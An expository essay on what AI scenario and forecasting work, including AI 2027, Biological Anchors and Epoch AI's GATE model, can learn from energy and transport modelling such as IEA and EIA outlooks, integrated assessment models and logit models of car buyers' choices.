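# What AI scenario work can learn from energy and transport scenario modelling

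## Scenarios, forecasts and the models behind them

Scenario modelling is a way of studying the future by describing several possible versions of it and working out, usually on a computer, what each would involve. Energy and transport analysts have done this with large models for about fifty years. Governments use the results to set fuel standards and plan power grids, and companies use them to decide what to build. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) took up scenarios much later. They face some of the same difficulties, including technologies that depend on one another, buyers and firms whose choices are hard to predict, and policies that may change halfway. Energy and transport analysts have a long record of old projections to compare with what happened, but AI researchers do not.

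### Three labels for a number

A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future, given stated assumptions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, publishes several each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, describes the main ones in the latest edition. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet enacted. For the net-zero scenario, the modellers instead start with a target of 1.5°C of warming in 2100 and work back to what would have to happen to meet it.

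Projected fuel use for Japanese cars shows how much such choices affect results. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), new cars in Japan use about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030 under both policy scenarios. Fuel use then stays at 4 in the Current Policies scenario, which holds the standard constant, but falls to about 3 by 2050 in the Stated Policies scenario. The IEA calls neither a forecast. *European Energy Vision 2060* (Barani, Löffler and colleagues, 2025) uses a typology in which both would be exploratory scenarios, concerned with what might happen, while a net zero scenario is normative, concerned with how to reach a goal.

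A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, issues forecasts every month. In its October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the agency expected Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, to average $105 a barrel in the last quarter of 2026, $14 more than it had expected a month before. The forecast also rests on assumptions, such as that oil flows from the Middle East stay constrained until the end of the year, but the agency adopts them as its own best guess. According to headlines in China's National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026), the agency's estimate of the average Brent price for 2026 fell from $95 in May to $82 in July, then rose to $97 in November. Forecasters are supposed to revise their estimates as news arrives. The IEA's main scenarios,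 Evans notes, changed little from the year before, despite the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that was driving the oil price.

A projection is a model's calculation of what would happen if its assumptions held, with no claim that they will. The EIA also publishes projections out to 2050 every year. In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), battery-electric vehicles make up 40–46% of the cars and light trucks on American roads in 2050 if federal tailpipe standards for model years 2027 to 2032 stay in place. Without those standards the same model gives about 18%, and the agency predicts neither outcome. An explanatory note, EIA (2016), describes the central case as a calculation of what might happen under existing law.

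The terms "scenario" and "projection" overlap in practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes scenarios as "neither predictions, projections nor forecasts" in its poster *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, while the EIA uses "scenarios" and "projections" for the same eleven cases. The simplest way to distinguish them is to use "scenario" for the assumptions and the story, and "projection" for the numbers a model computes from them.

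The label decides what counts as a mistake. Take the figure of 46% and suppose that the true share in 2050 is 20%. As a forecast, 46% is wrong by 26 points. As a projection it needs a second look, because if Washington dropped the standards along the way the fair comparison is with 18%, and then the model missed by only 2. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the inputs its users assumed, *x\** for the inputs that came about and *y* for the outcome:

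*y* − *f*(*x*) = [*f*(*x\**) − *f*(*x*)] + [*y* − *f*(*x\**)]

In the example, −26 = −28 + 2, where −28 is the error from the inputs and 2 is the error from the model. A forecaster is responsible for the total error, while someone who publishes a projection is responsible for the model error and for stating *x* clearly. A scenario writer is responsible for choosing a future worth thinking through, in this case one with strict standards, and for making its parts fit together, with enough chargers and power stations for that many electric cars.

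If modellers can blame every miss on the inputs, nobody can ever show that a model is bad. To prevent this abuse, modellers can publish their inputs and later compare their scenarios with what happened, as the EIA does for its central cases in a retrospective after each even-year edition. But a planner who must size a power line today still gets no guidance from that comparison on which inputs to believe.

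Planners tend to solve that problem by picking the central case. A reference scenario assumes that current policies or trends continue, and analysts use it for comparison. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines it more broadly, as any scenario used as the starting point of a comparison. In 2026 the EIA renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

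### From war planning to climate pathways

Military strategists used scenarios first, and Royal Dutch Shell brought them into energy and business in the late 1960s, as Barani and colleagues recount. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote out chains of events that might start a nuclear war. Shell's planners wrote stories about oil and, according to the company, had presented its managers with the possibility of a supply crisis before the Arab embargo of October 1973. These scenarios were mainly narratives, with calculations secondary. A common method, still widely used for energy, is to choose the two most important uncertainties, give each two outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations.

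The embargo also pushed governments towards large computer models. In 1974 American officials assembled the Project Independence Evaluation System, which calculated the prices at which supply of each fuel matched demand. The model behind today's *Annual Energy Outlook* descends from it. A few years later, laboratories in the United States and West Germany built a model for the IEA called MARKAL, which finds the cheapest mix of technologies able to meet a given demand.

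Climate researchers then took up scenarios because they needed estimates of future emissions. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces how the panel supplied them. The first set, for the panel's 1990 report, had four scenarios, and the second, in 1992, had six. By 2000 a writing team of fifty had produced forty, arranged along two axes, regional to global and economic to environmental. In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios itself and left the work to researchers, who settled on a grid. One side has five stories about population, growth and politics, and the other has seven levels of warming influence. The grid lets climate modellers and economists work separately and still compare results.

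Most of the numbers in that grid come from integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine the economy, technology and another system, such as the climate, in one calculation. The IPCC glossary distinguishes two classes of IAM. One represents energy and land use in detail. The other has a simpler economy but includes the cost of climate damage, and economists use it to estimate the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The panel's fifth assessment drew on about thirty IAMs. *Scenarios* records the criticism that using so few models narrows the range of futures policymakers see. Many of the models minimise cost and discount the future, and critics say these two features lead them to rely heavily on technologies for removing carbon from the air, which do not yet exist at scale.

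The chapter also warns about labels such as "baseline" and "business as usual", which researchers applied to scenarios that nobody had issued as forecasts. Researchers repeatedly used one high-emission scenario from the 1992 set as their baseline, although its makers had recommended using the full range. Later, many papers treated RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, as "business as usual" until critics pointed out that its assumptions about coal were implausible and out of date.

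### The AI versions

AI scenarios come in three forms, the first of which is a single dated narrative. The best-known example is AI 2027, which a small group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on policy at OpenAI. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, and systems far beyond human ability follow by early 2028, while the United States and China race each other and cut corners on safety. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the contributors, states the aim as either making a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or getting people to say specifically why they disagree.

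By the definitions above, AI 2027 is a scenario that contains a forecast. Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff in AI research had moved to 2028 before publication, and others on the team had later dates. They kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. The post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so the team thought events would probably run slower. A reader who sees only the title will take it for a prediction, much as readers of climate papers did with RCP8.5.

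The second form is a quantitative model with adjustable settings. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020) estimates how much computing power, or compute, it might take to train an AI that matches the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) adds a loop in which AI gradually takes over tasks, including AI research, and visitors to its web page can change the inputs and see how the dates change. Epoch AI's GATE closely resembles the climate IAMs. All of these models produce projections in the strict sense. According to the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the Cotra and Davidson models are shaping expectations about AI in research, industry and government, but independent researchers have not yet tested such models as rigorously as their influence warrants.

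The third form, a small set of contrasting futures in the style of Shell's scenarios, is more useful to governments and strategic planners. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five such scenarios for 2030, ranging from one in which AI disappoints to one in which highly capable but unpredictable systems spread. Officials can use such a set to test a policy against each future without agreeing on which one will happen.

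Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be used more like scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for a Taiwan crisis without first agreeing on its odds, and they want officials to treat forecasts of human-level AI the same way. That is sound advice for a contingency planner, but events can no longer prove a forecast wrong if people use it only as a scenario, and a young field needs to be proved wrong fairly often. They also call for systematic comparison of AI models' predictions with outcomes, which only works if somebody keeps making forecasts and standing by them.

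### When a borrowed method helps

A method from energy or transport modelling is worth borrowing for AI if analysts can measure its inputs, the relations it assumes are likely to last, and people can check its results in time to act on them. A method that fails the first two conditions will still produce precise-looking numbers.

Cars meet the first condition easily, because governments register them and a car in 1990 was recognisably the same object as a car today. For AI, spending and compute are fairly measurable, and Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with predictive value. Capability is much harder to measure, because leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often saturate within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. There is also no settled definition of what to forecast. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median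 date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before.

AI's short history is a particular problem for the second condition. Vehicles stay on American roads for an average of 18 to 28 years, by the EIA's figures, so most of those that will be on the road in five years are there already, and a modeller can misjudge sales somewhat and still estimate the fleet roughly correctly. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, and the regularities that link compute to performance entered the literature only in 2020. Energy modellers have also been able to leave out disruptive technologies, which AI scenarios cannot do because such technologies are their subject. The EIA wrote in 2016 that its central case generally follows technological evolution and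 that it does not try to identify disruptive technologies or their timing.

The number of decision-makers matters too. Millions of households buy cars, and their individual quirks largely cancel out in the total. Only a handful of firms build the most advanced AI, so one board's decision, or one government's order to a single company, can change the whole projection. Those firms also hold much of the relevant data. Another difference is that AI helps to build AI. In February 2026 OpenAI described its new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as instrumental in creating itself. Energy models include feedbacks, such as costs that fall as production grows, but energy products do not carry out the research that improves them. When a product does, a small error in the estimated strength of the feedback compounds with every round. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important early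 sign of rapid gains, and they expect firms to be reluctant to share figures on it.

The speed of AI development does help with the third condition, because many claims about AI can be checked within one or two years, whereas nobody can check the EIA's electric-car figure for 2050 for another 24. So far the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, and the checking has to keep pace with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates by the end of that year. The European Commission revises its reference scenario for energy and transport every three or four years. An AI scenario revised that rarely would be several generations of models out of date before anyone corrected it.

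## Linking technologies, markets and policy in one model

An integrated assessment model (IAM) links technologies, markets and policy, so a change in one part, such as a new carbon tax, affects fuel use, prices and growth. Climate scientists are planning CMIP7, the next round of comparisons between their models, around seven emission scenarios. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, each scenario comes from a single run of one IAM. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, released a model of the same kind for AI and the world economy, but it is easier to learn how such models work from energy.

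### One run, step by step

MESSAGE comes from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. It is a process-based IAM, which means it represents individual technologies such as gas turbines and oil refineries instead of using a single figure for energy. To start a run, modellers use the population and income in the scenario's story to work out how much heat, industrial energy and transport each of about a dozen world regions will demand in each period until 2100.

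Next, the modellers list hundreds of technologies and enter what each one consumes and produces, what it costs to build and run, how long it lasts and how much it emits. They then add constraints, such as that supply must meet demand in every region and period, power plants cannot exceed their capacity, oil fields run out, and new industries cannot grow faster than a set rate. They also add policy at this stage, as a carbon tax or a cap on emissions.

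The computer then searches for the cheapest plan that respects all the constraints. In simplified form it minimises

total cost = sum over all periods *t* and technologies *i* of (*k* × *n* + *c* × *x*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *n* is a technology's new capacity, *k* is the cost of building one unit of capacity, *x* is the technology's output, and *c* is the running cost per unit of output. The discount rate *r* makes later costs count for less. At 5% a year, a dollar spent in fifty years counts for about nine cents today.

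The price of electricity is an output of the model, equal to the cost of supplying one more unit. Suppose a region has coal plants that deliver power at $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and emit a tonne of carbon dioxide for each MWh, and clean plants that deliver it at $80. If emissions have already reached the ceiling, any extra MWh has to come from a clean plant, so electricity costs $80. Cutting one more tonne means moving one MWh from coal to clean, which costs $30, and that is the carbon price. Many of the carbon prices in climate reports are calculated this way, and no government has ever charged them.

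Higher electricity prices reduce demand, and the IIASA modellers account for this with a small model of the whole economy called MACRO. If the price rises from $50 to $80, users might cut their consumption by a tenth. MESSAGE then runs again with the lower demand. If the region now needs fewer clean plants, or none, the price falls and demand partly recovers. The two models exchange prices and demand until the values stop changing.

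The result is the plan of somebody who controls the whole energy system and cares only about cost. McCollum, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the behavioral realism of global integrated assessment models*, explain that IAMs contain "representative agents" instead of individual decision-makers. These agents are averages that behave as if they were perfectly rational and fully informed. The team put more realistic car buyers into a version of MESSAGE and found that the shift to low-carbon cars could slow down. Other sectors might then have to cut emissions by more than earlier studies had estimated. A model of the car market alone could not have shown this effect on other sectors.

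### Foresight and the links between modules

MESSAGE normally solves for all periods at once, an approach called perfect foresight, so fuel costs and carbon taxes in 2060 affect its decisions for 2030. Other IAMs, such as GCAM from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, solve one period, fix the result and move on to the next.

Whether a model solves all periods together or one at a time can change what gets built. For example, a utility needs one plant for two periods. A coal plant costs 40 to build and 10 per period to run, while a wind farm costs 65 to build and nothing to run. A carbon tax will add 30 to the cost of running the coal plant in the second period. If the model solves both periods together, coal costs 40 + 10 + 40 = 90, so the utility builds the wind farm. If it solves them one at a time, the utility doesn't know about the tax, expects coal to cost 60 and builds the coal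 plant. When the tax arrives, running the coal plant costs 40, which is still less than the 65 for a new wind farm, so the utility keeps it open.

Perfect foresight suits asking what would be sensible if everybody believed an announced policy, while a period-by-period run is closer to a world in which nobody believes it. Real investors are somewhere in between, and some modellers assume that investors can see only a decade or two ahead.

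Modellers also have to decide how tightly to connect the parts. A hard-linked model solves all its equations in one calculation. The best-known example is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus, which represents growth, emissions, warming and climate damage in a few equations. Hard-linking keeps the results consistent with each other, but the model has to stay fairly small. In a loosely linked system, separate models exchange files, so specialists can keep each one detailed. However, the results may conflict. For example, the energy model may use wood at a price too low for the land-use model to produce any. Modellers using MESSAGE and MACRO avoid such conflicts by passing results back and forth until the two models match. Many studies pass results from one model to the next only once, with no feedback.

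### How a small price difference flips a market

In the cost formula above, doubling a plant's output doubles its running cost and changes nothing else, so a small change in cost can reverse the cheapest plan. Suppose gas power costs $50 per MWh, wind power costs $51 and a region needs 100 MWh. The cheapest plan is to get all 100 MWh from gas. If the cost of gas power rises by $2, the cheapest plan is to get all 100 MWh from wind, though this 4% change is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about costs in 2040. Modellers call this penny-switching. Critics found it in a 1981 IIASA energy study, whose large fleet of fast breeder reactors depended on small differences in assumed cost.

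Real markets rarely switch all at once to the cheapest technology, because sites, buyers and contracts differ, so modellers add something to slow the switch. The simplest method is a limit on growth. If wind starts with 5% of the market and its share can grow by at most 15% a year, it can reach only 20% after ten years, however cheap it is. With a limit of 25% a year, it can reach 47%. Costs then determine only which way the market moves, and the modeller's growth limit determines wind's share in year ten.

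Modellers can also let costs rise with use, since developers take the windiest sites first. If the first wind farms cost $40 per MWh and each further percentage point of the market adds 20 cents, wind takes half the market when gas costs $50 and 55% when gas costs $51. Modellers can also split buyers into groups that face different costs, as McCollum and colleagues did, or use a logit model, a formula that gives the more expensive option some share of the market. All of these methods make the curves look more like history, but each needs at least one more parameter, which the modeller has to set by judgement if there are no data for it.

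### GATE, an IAM for AI

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. Its three modules are hard-linked in one optimisation with one-year steps.

The AI development module turns money into "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Hardware research makes new chips better, and software research makes every existing chip more useful as well. In both cases the model uses a formula from growth economics:

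growth rate of efficiency = *θ* × *H*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*

*H* is the efficiency already reached, *I* is research spending and *θ* is a scaling constant. A positive *φ* means that improvements get harder to find. With the paper's value of 0.14 for *λ*, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Both kinds of efficiency have a ceiling, and chips wear out at 30% a year.

Adjustment costs do the job that growth limits do in MESSAGE. Factories for advanced chips take about two years to build, so expanding in a hurry is expensive. If *g* is the fraction by which buyers add to the world's stock of AI hardware in a year, the default settings multiply its normal price by

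[(1 + 2*g*)⁴ − 1] / 8*g*

Adding 10% costs about a third more than normal, adding 50% costs nearly four times as much, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. For ordinary capital, such as offices and machinery, adding 100% in a year costs only 50% more than normal.

The automation module links effective compute to the share of all work tasks that AI can do. The share starts at 10% and reaches 100% when training one system uses 10^36.5 operations, an estimate taken from Cotra's Biological Anchors. By default, the team set the share to begin rising at about 10^30.5 operations, compared with 10^25.7 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. Once the rise begins, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. Giving a system more compute while it works can replace some of the training, up to a limit. The planner uses the rest of the compute to run "digital workers",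 which substitute perfectly for people at any task that AI can do.

The macroeconomic module combines people, digital workers and capital into world output. It treats tasks as complements, so the ones that only people can do hold back all the others. Suppose AI performs a fraction *f* of tasks in unlimited quantity and the displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks. With the default settings, and before anyone builds a single new factory, output rises by a factor of

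(1 − *f*)^(−1.65)

Output is multiplied by 1.8 at 30% automation and by about 45 at 90%. Spread over three years, the 80% gain is growth of 22% a year. Part of the extra output goes into more chips and research, which lead to further automation.

A single planner makes all the decisions. It divides each year's output between consumption, capital, chips and the two kinds of research to maximise the discounted well-being of an average household. It also knows in advance how much compute full automation will take. The model has no firms, prices, wages or interest rates.

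### What comes out of GATE, and what drives it

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with default settings, the model's planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025 and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% a year recently. The large investment comes first because the planner foresees the reward, the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labour. The five large technology companies that the IEA follows spent a little over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, about a sixtieth of the planner's figure.

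Potlogea and Ho call the growth figure extremely unlikely, and they cannot say for certain why the investment figure is so far off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of the dynamics rather than relying on the numbers. Epoch AI's documentation adds that the results are conditional on the assumptions and are not the group's own forecasts. They are projections, although a growth rate for a named year is bound to attract attention as a forecast.

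GATE users can switch on three additions that slow growth. In the first, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In the second, investors are unsure how far automation can go. The third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. When Potlogea and Ho used all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything observed. Energy modellers usually force the first period of a run to match recent statistics and limit how fast the system can move away from them. GATE has steep adjustment costs, but a planner who is certain of the reward still accepts them.

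The speed depends mostly on the compute needed for full automation, the point at which automation starts to rise and how strongly tasks limit one another. The evidence for all three is thin. The allowed range for the compute requirement runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of a hundred million. The paper also gives two different defaults for the ceiling on software progress, ten thousand times today's efficiency in one place and a hundred thousand times in another.

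The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried GATE's settings for *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Delaying the start of the rise moved the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Even the slowest settings the web version accepted gave 10% growth in 2030. They objected that a scenario tool should allow for a future in which AI does not take off. This omission is a serious fault because an analyst cannot use GATE to test a policy against disappointing AI, a case that the British government's set of five futures includes.

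Other objections concern GATE's structure. The model uses one number for how well any task substitutes for any other, so trimming hedges can replace driving buses as easily as washing hair can replace cutting it. Benzell and Fradkin thought it absurd to suppose that anyone knows this number. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought the relation between people and AI would change as AI improved, and that the model's predictions might not hold if it did. He praised the distinction between hardware and software progress, which he had not seen before in a model of this sort. He also noted that a planner's solution would match the market's if markets were complete and research had no side effects. AI research does have side effects, including knowledge that rivals can copy and risks that fall on people other than the developers, and Golub wanted the model to represent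 them with taxes and subsidies.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI forecasting and reviewed the paper, had the opposite worry. He thought its assumptions about AI research in effect ignored the possibility that AI becomes much better or faster than people. He also could not tell which of the model's many components made any difference. Erdil and colleagues concede much of this. They list training data, technical progress outside AI, competition between AI firms, new kinds of work, the difference between manual and office tasks, and electricity supply among their omissions. Potlogea and Ho take some comfort that critics attack the model from both sides, but this is weak support because errors in opposite directions may differ in size.

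### AI inside energy and climate models

Energy analysts have started instead with AI as a new source of demand. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* set out four cases for data centres. In the central case, data centres use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. By 2035, their use ranges from roughly 700 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year if adoption slows to more than 1,700 if it takes off. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* puts the high case 45% above the central one, at about 4.4% of world electricity demand.

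The newest figures have barely changed that central path. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency still expects data centres' use to double by 2030, from about 485 TWh in 2025 to nearly 1,000 TWh, and that of AI-focused centres to triple. The IEA projects that world consumption will rise from 28,200 to 33,600 TWh over the same period, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres would account for roughly a tenth of the increase.

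The projection has not gone up despite the boom in investment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging, some of which take years to obtain. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says the bottlenecks make aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but the money now going into removing them could allow an even higher case after 2030. An analyst who extrapolated from spending alone would miss both the delay and the possible catch-up.

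Linking AI to energy also shows the rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology uses more energy overall because people use it so much more. The electricity needed per AI task is falling faster than any efficiency improvement the IEA has seen in energy. Total electricity use is still rising because more people use AI and newer uses, such as agents that work on their own for long periods, need more power. If the electricity per task halved every year for five years and total electricity use still tripled, people would be running 96 times as many tasks.

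The IEA's cases take AI uptake largely as given and calculate the electricity it would need, whereas GATE models uptake but leaves out electricity. That omission can matter. If only a tenth of the planner's $25 trillion were spent on AI chips, at the GATE paper's price of $40,000 each, it would buy about 62 million chips. At one kilowatt each, including cooling, those chips would use some 550 TWh a year if they ran constantly, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

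*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) used expert judgement to add AI to an IAM. Experts from universities, campaign groups and technology companies were asked which effects AI might plausibly have on energy use up to 2040, and how large those effects might be. The study turned their answers into scenarios that combine AI growth, climate policy and AI policy, and ran these through the model. Cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 2040 ranged from 1.4% below to 11% above a baseline without AI. If the world kept emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year until then, that would be anything from a saving of about 8 billion tonnes to an extra 65 billion or so. Because the size of AI's effects came from the experts, the IAM can show what follows from their judgement but cannot test it.

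In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) used the tightest link, building AI into the equations of DICE. In their modest case, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth in income per person settles at 2.1% a year. In their transformative case, it resembles the Industrial Revolution and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. With weak climate policy, annual emissions in 2100 rise from 62 billion tonnes without AI to 76 billion in the modest case and 111 billion in the transformative one, adding 0.1°C and 0.8°C of warming respectively.

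A study of data centres alone would have missed much of this. In the modest case, a larger economy adds 12.8 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100, more than the 9.9 billion from computing, and useful applications of AI offset only part of the total. To cancel the rest, AI would have to reduce the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28%, or by about 90% in the transformative case. Strict climate policy also makes it worthwhile to invest more in AI, because it limits the warming that would damage the economy in which AI earns its return. In the transformative case, meeting a 2°C limit raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5% of output to nearly 13%.

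Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to put a range around their emission and temperature curves. The simulations vary three parameters, which concern AI's emissions and how far AI helps people adapt to warming. They do not vary the growth rate, so the shaded bands around the curves leave out uncertainty about growth. Yet emissions in the two growth futures differ by 35 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and the paper finds that how the planner divides money between AI and cutting emissions depends mainly on AI's economic prospects.

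## Modelling what buyers and firms choose

A technology changes an energy system only once people buy it, so every model needs a rule for who buys what. MESSAGE searches for the cheapest plan, and GATE has a planner instead of buyers. Energy modellers have since tried to represent customers more realistically, often starting with car buyers.

### One buyer who always does the sums

Early modellers settled for one average, fully informed buyer per region because each extra type of buyer adds computation, and because hardly anyone had worldwide data on buyers that a global model could use. The simplification lasted. McCollum and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of household efficiency policy, and all 12 models used in those studies assumed identical, perfectly rational households.

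Households often pass up equipment that costs more to buy but saves money later. Their mistakes seem to go mostly in one direction, so they may not cancel out when a model uses an average buyer. Economists measure this with the implicit discount rate, the interest rate at which a buyer's choice would make financial sense. *Making the Implicit Explicit* (Schleich, Gassmann and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one appliance costs €120 to buy and €20 to run, another costs €100 to buy and €50 to run, and both last a year. Paying the extra €20 saves €30 in running costs, a return of 50%, so somebody who still buys the €100 appliance has an implicit rate of at least 50%.

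*Mind the Gap* (Stadelmann, 2017) collects estimates of the discount rates implied by buyers' choices across many products. They range from 2% to 45% a year for cars and from 39% to 300% for refrigerators. A saving of $100 a year for ten years is worth $772 today at a rate of 5% but only $309 at 30%, so a modeller who assumes 5% when buyers act as if the rate were 30% will project far more sales of efficient equipment than actually occur.

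Buyers' discount rates also vary. Meier and Whittier (1983) compared sales of two refrigerators that differed only in price and electricity use. About two-fifths of the buyers behaved as if their rate were above 60%, and another two-fifths as if it were below 35%. Newell and Siikamäki (2015), in *Individual Time Preferences and Energy Efficiency*, found higher rates among people with less education, low incomes or low credit scores.

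A high implicit discount rate does not prove that buyers are foolish because, as Stadelmann points out, the estimate includes the effects of anything the economist left out, such as search time or differences in quality. In one experiment, telling buyers the yearly running cost of each light bulb lowered their implicit rates, but only to around 100%. Schleich and colleagues argue that a high rate alone cannot guide policy, because policymakers also need to know its cause. For example, a cheap loan helps a family without savings, but it does not change the incentives of a landlord who buys the boiler while the tenant pays for the fuel.

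Households also tend to choose the type of car they already know, and the cars they see around them influence what they buy next. McCollum and colleagues compared ten widely used IAMs and found neither effect in any of them. Some modelling teams had instead raised the discount rate for particular buyers or technologies, so one number represented everything from impatience to a lack of information.

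### Splitting a market with a logit model

A logit model gives every option some share of the market:

share of option *i* = exp(−*β* × *C*ᵢ) / sum over all options *j* of exp(−*β* × *C*ⱼ)

*C* is the full cost of an option, which is its price plus its disutility cost, a money value for drawbacks such as short driving range. The sensitivity *β* sets how strongly buyers react to differences in *C*. If *β* is zero, all options get equal shares. If *β* is very large, the option with the lowest *C* gets nearly the whole market, as in a simple cost-minimising model.

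Suppose a new car is priced $2,000 below an ordinary one but has a disutility cost of $5,000, and *β* is 0.5 per $1,000. Its full cost is $3,000 higher, so for each buyer of the ordinary car there are exp(−1.5) = 0.22 buyers of the new one. Its share is 0.22 / 1.22, or about 18%. If nobody minded the drawbacks, there would be exp(1) = 2.7 buyers for each buyer of the ordinary car, and the share would be about 73%, which is 55 percentage points higher.

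The logit model is known to overstate the combined share of options that are nearly identical. Suppose an electric car and a petrol car each have half the market, and a second company brings out a copy of the electric car. The model gives each of the three cars a third of the market, so the electric share rises to two-thirds although the copy offers buyers nothing new. Modellers correct this by nesting the choices, so that buyers first pick electric or petrol and then pick a brand. An analyst modelling how office work is split between human staff and several similar chatbots needs the same correction.

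Logit models are hard to fit into a model that searches for the cheapest plan. Ramea, Bunch and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of behavioral effects from vehicle choice models*, divided American car buyers into 36 segments and added disutility costs to the price of each vehicle. They then split each segment into clones and varied the clones' remaining preferences at random. Each clone buys the car that is cheapest for it, so the clones together buy several types.

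### The price of an electric car's drawbacks

McCollum and colleagues did something similar for the whole world in MESSAGE-Transport, their version of MESSAGE. They divided the drivers in each of eleven regions into 27 groups by whether they live in a city, a suburb or the country, how readily they take up new technology, and how much they drive. For the disutility costs they used MA3T, a model of the American car market from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and priced five drawbacks.

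| Drawback | How the team priced it | Starting cost per vehicle in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Short range of battery cars | Rental cars for the days when the range is too short | $0 to $40,000 |
| Few refuelling stations | Extra time needed to reach one | $30,000 to $100,000 for hydrogen, $4,000 to $14,000 for natural gas |
| Unfamiliar technology | A premium that shrinks as the cars spread | −$2,400 for early adopters, up to $3,800 for late ones |
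| Few models on sale | A penalty that shrinks as sales grow | $7,500 |
| Charger | Installation | $1,000 |

The five together add between about 15% and 165% to the cost of a vehicle, depending on the buyer and the technology.

The team ran the model four times with the same carbon price, which reached $30 a tonne in 2040. With one rational buyer per region, the world bought 7.4 billion battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars between 2010 and 2100. Splitting the buyers into 27 groups with different driving habits, but no disutility costs, reduced this to 6.8 billion. With one average buyer and disutility costs, sales were only 131 million. With 27 groups, each with its own disutility costs, sales were 94 million, about 1% of the first figure, and cars' direct carbon dioxide emissions over the century were 29% higher than with the rational buyer.

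Almost all of the difference came from the disutility costs rather than the variety of buyers. The main reason is that McCollum and colleagues held these costs at their starting level, so a driver in 2090 worries about chargers as much as the first buyers did. They chose this as a simple illustration and said that it put their results for electric cars at the conservative end. They noted that the variety of buyers would matter more if the costs fell at different speeds for different groups.

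*Interaction of consumer preferences and climate policies in the global transition* (McCollum, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) used six global models to test the effect of buyers' worries about new types of car fading. In one set of runs, the disutility costs fell to nothing over two to three decades, as they might if governments and carmakers pushed hard for these cars. In the other, they stayed constant. Both sets had a carbon price of $100 a tonne, which costs a typical American driver about $500 a year. When the disutility costs fell, electric and hydrogen cars covered an average of 24% of the distance people travelled by car in 2050, with the models ranging from 15% to 34%. When the disutility costs stayed constant, the average was 1% and no model went above 3%.

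McCollum and colleagues concluded that a carbon price alone would not bring electric cars to the mass market. That conclusion depends on how they set up the runs. They decided in advance whether people's worries about the cars would fade, so a carbon price could not ease those worries by putting more of the cars on the road and making them familiar. They acknowledged this, but thought the price would have to be far above $100 to have such an effect.

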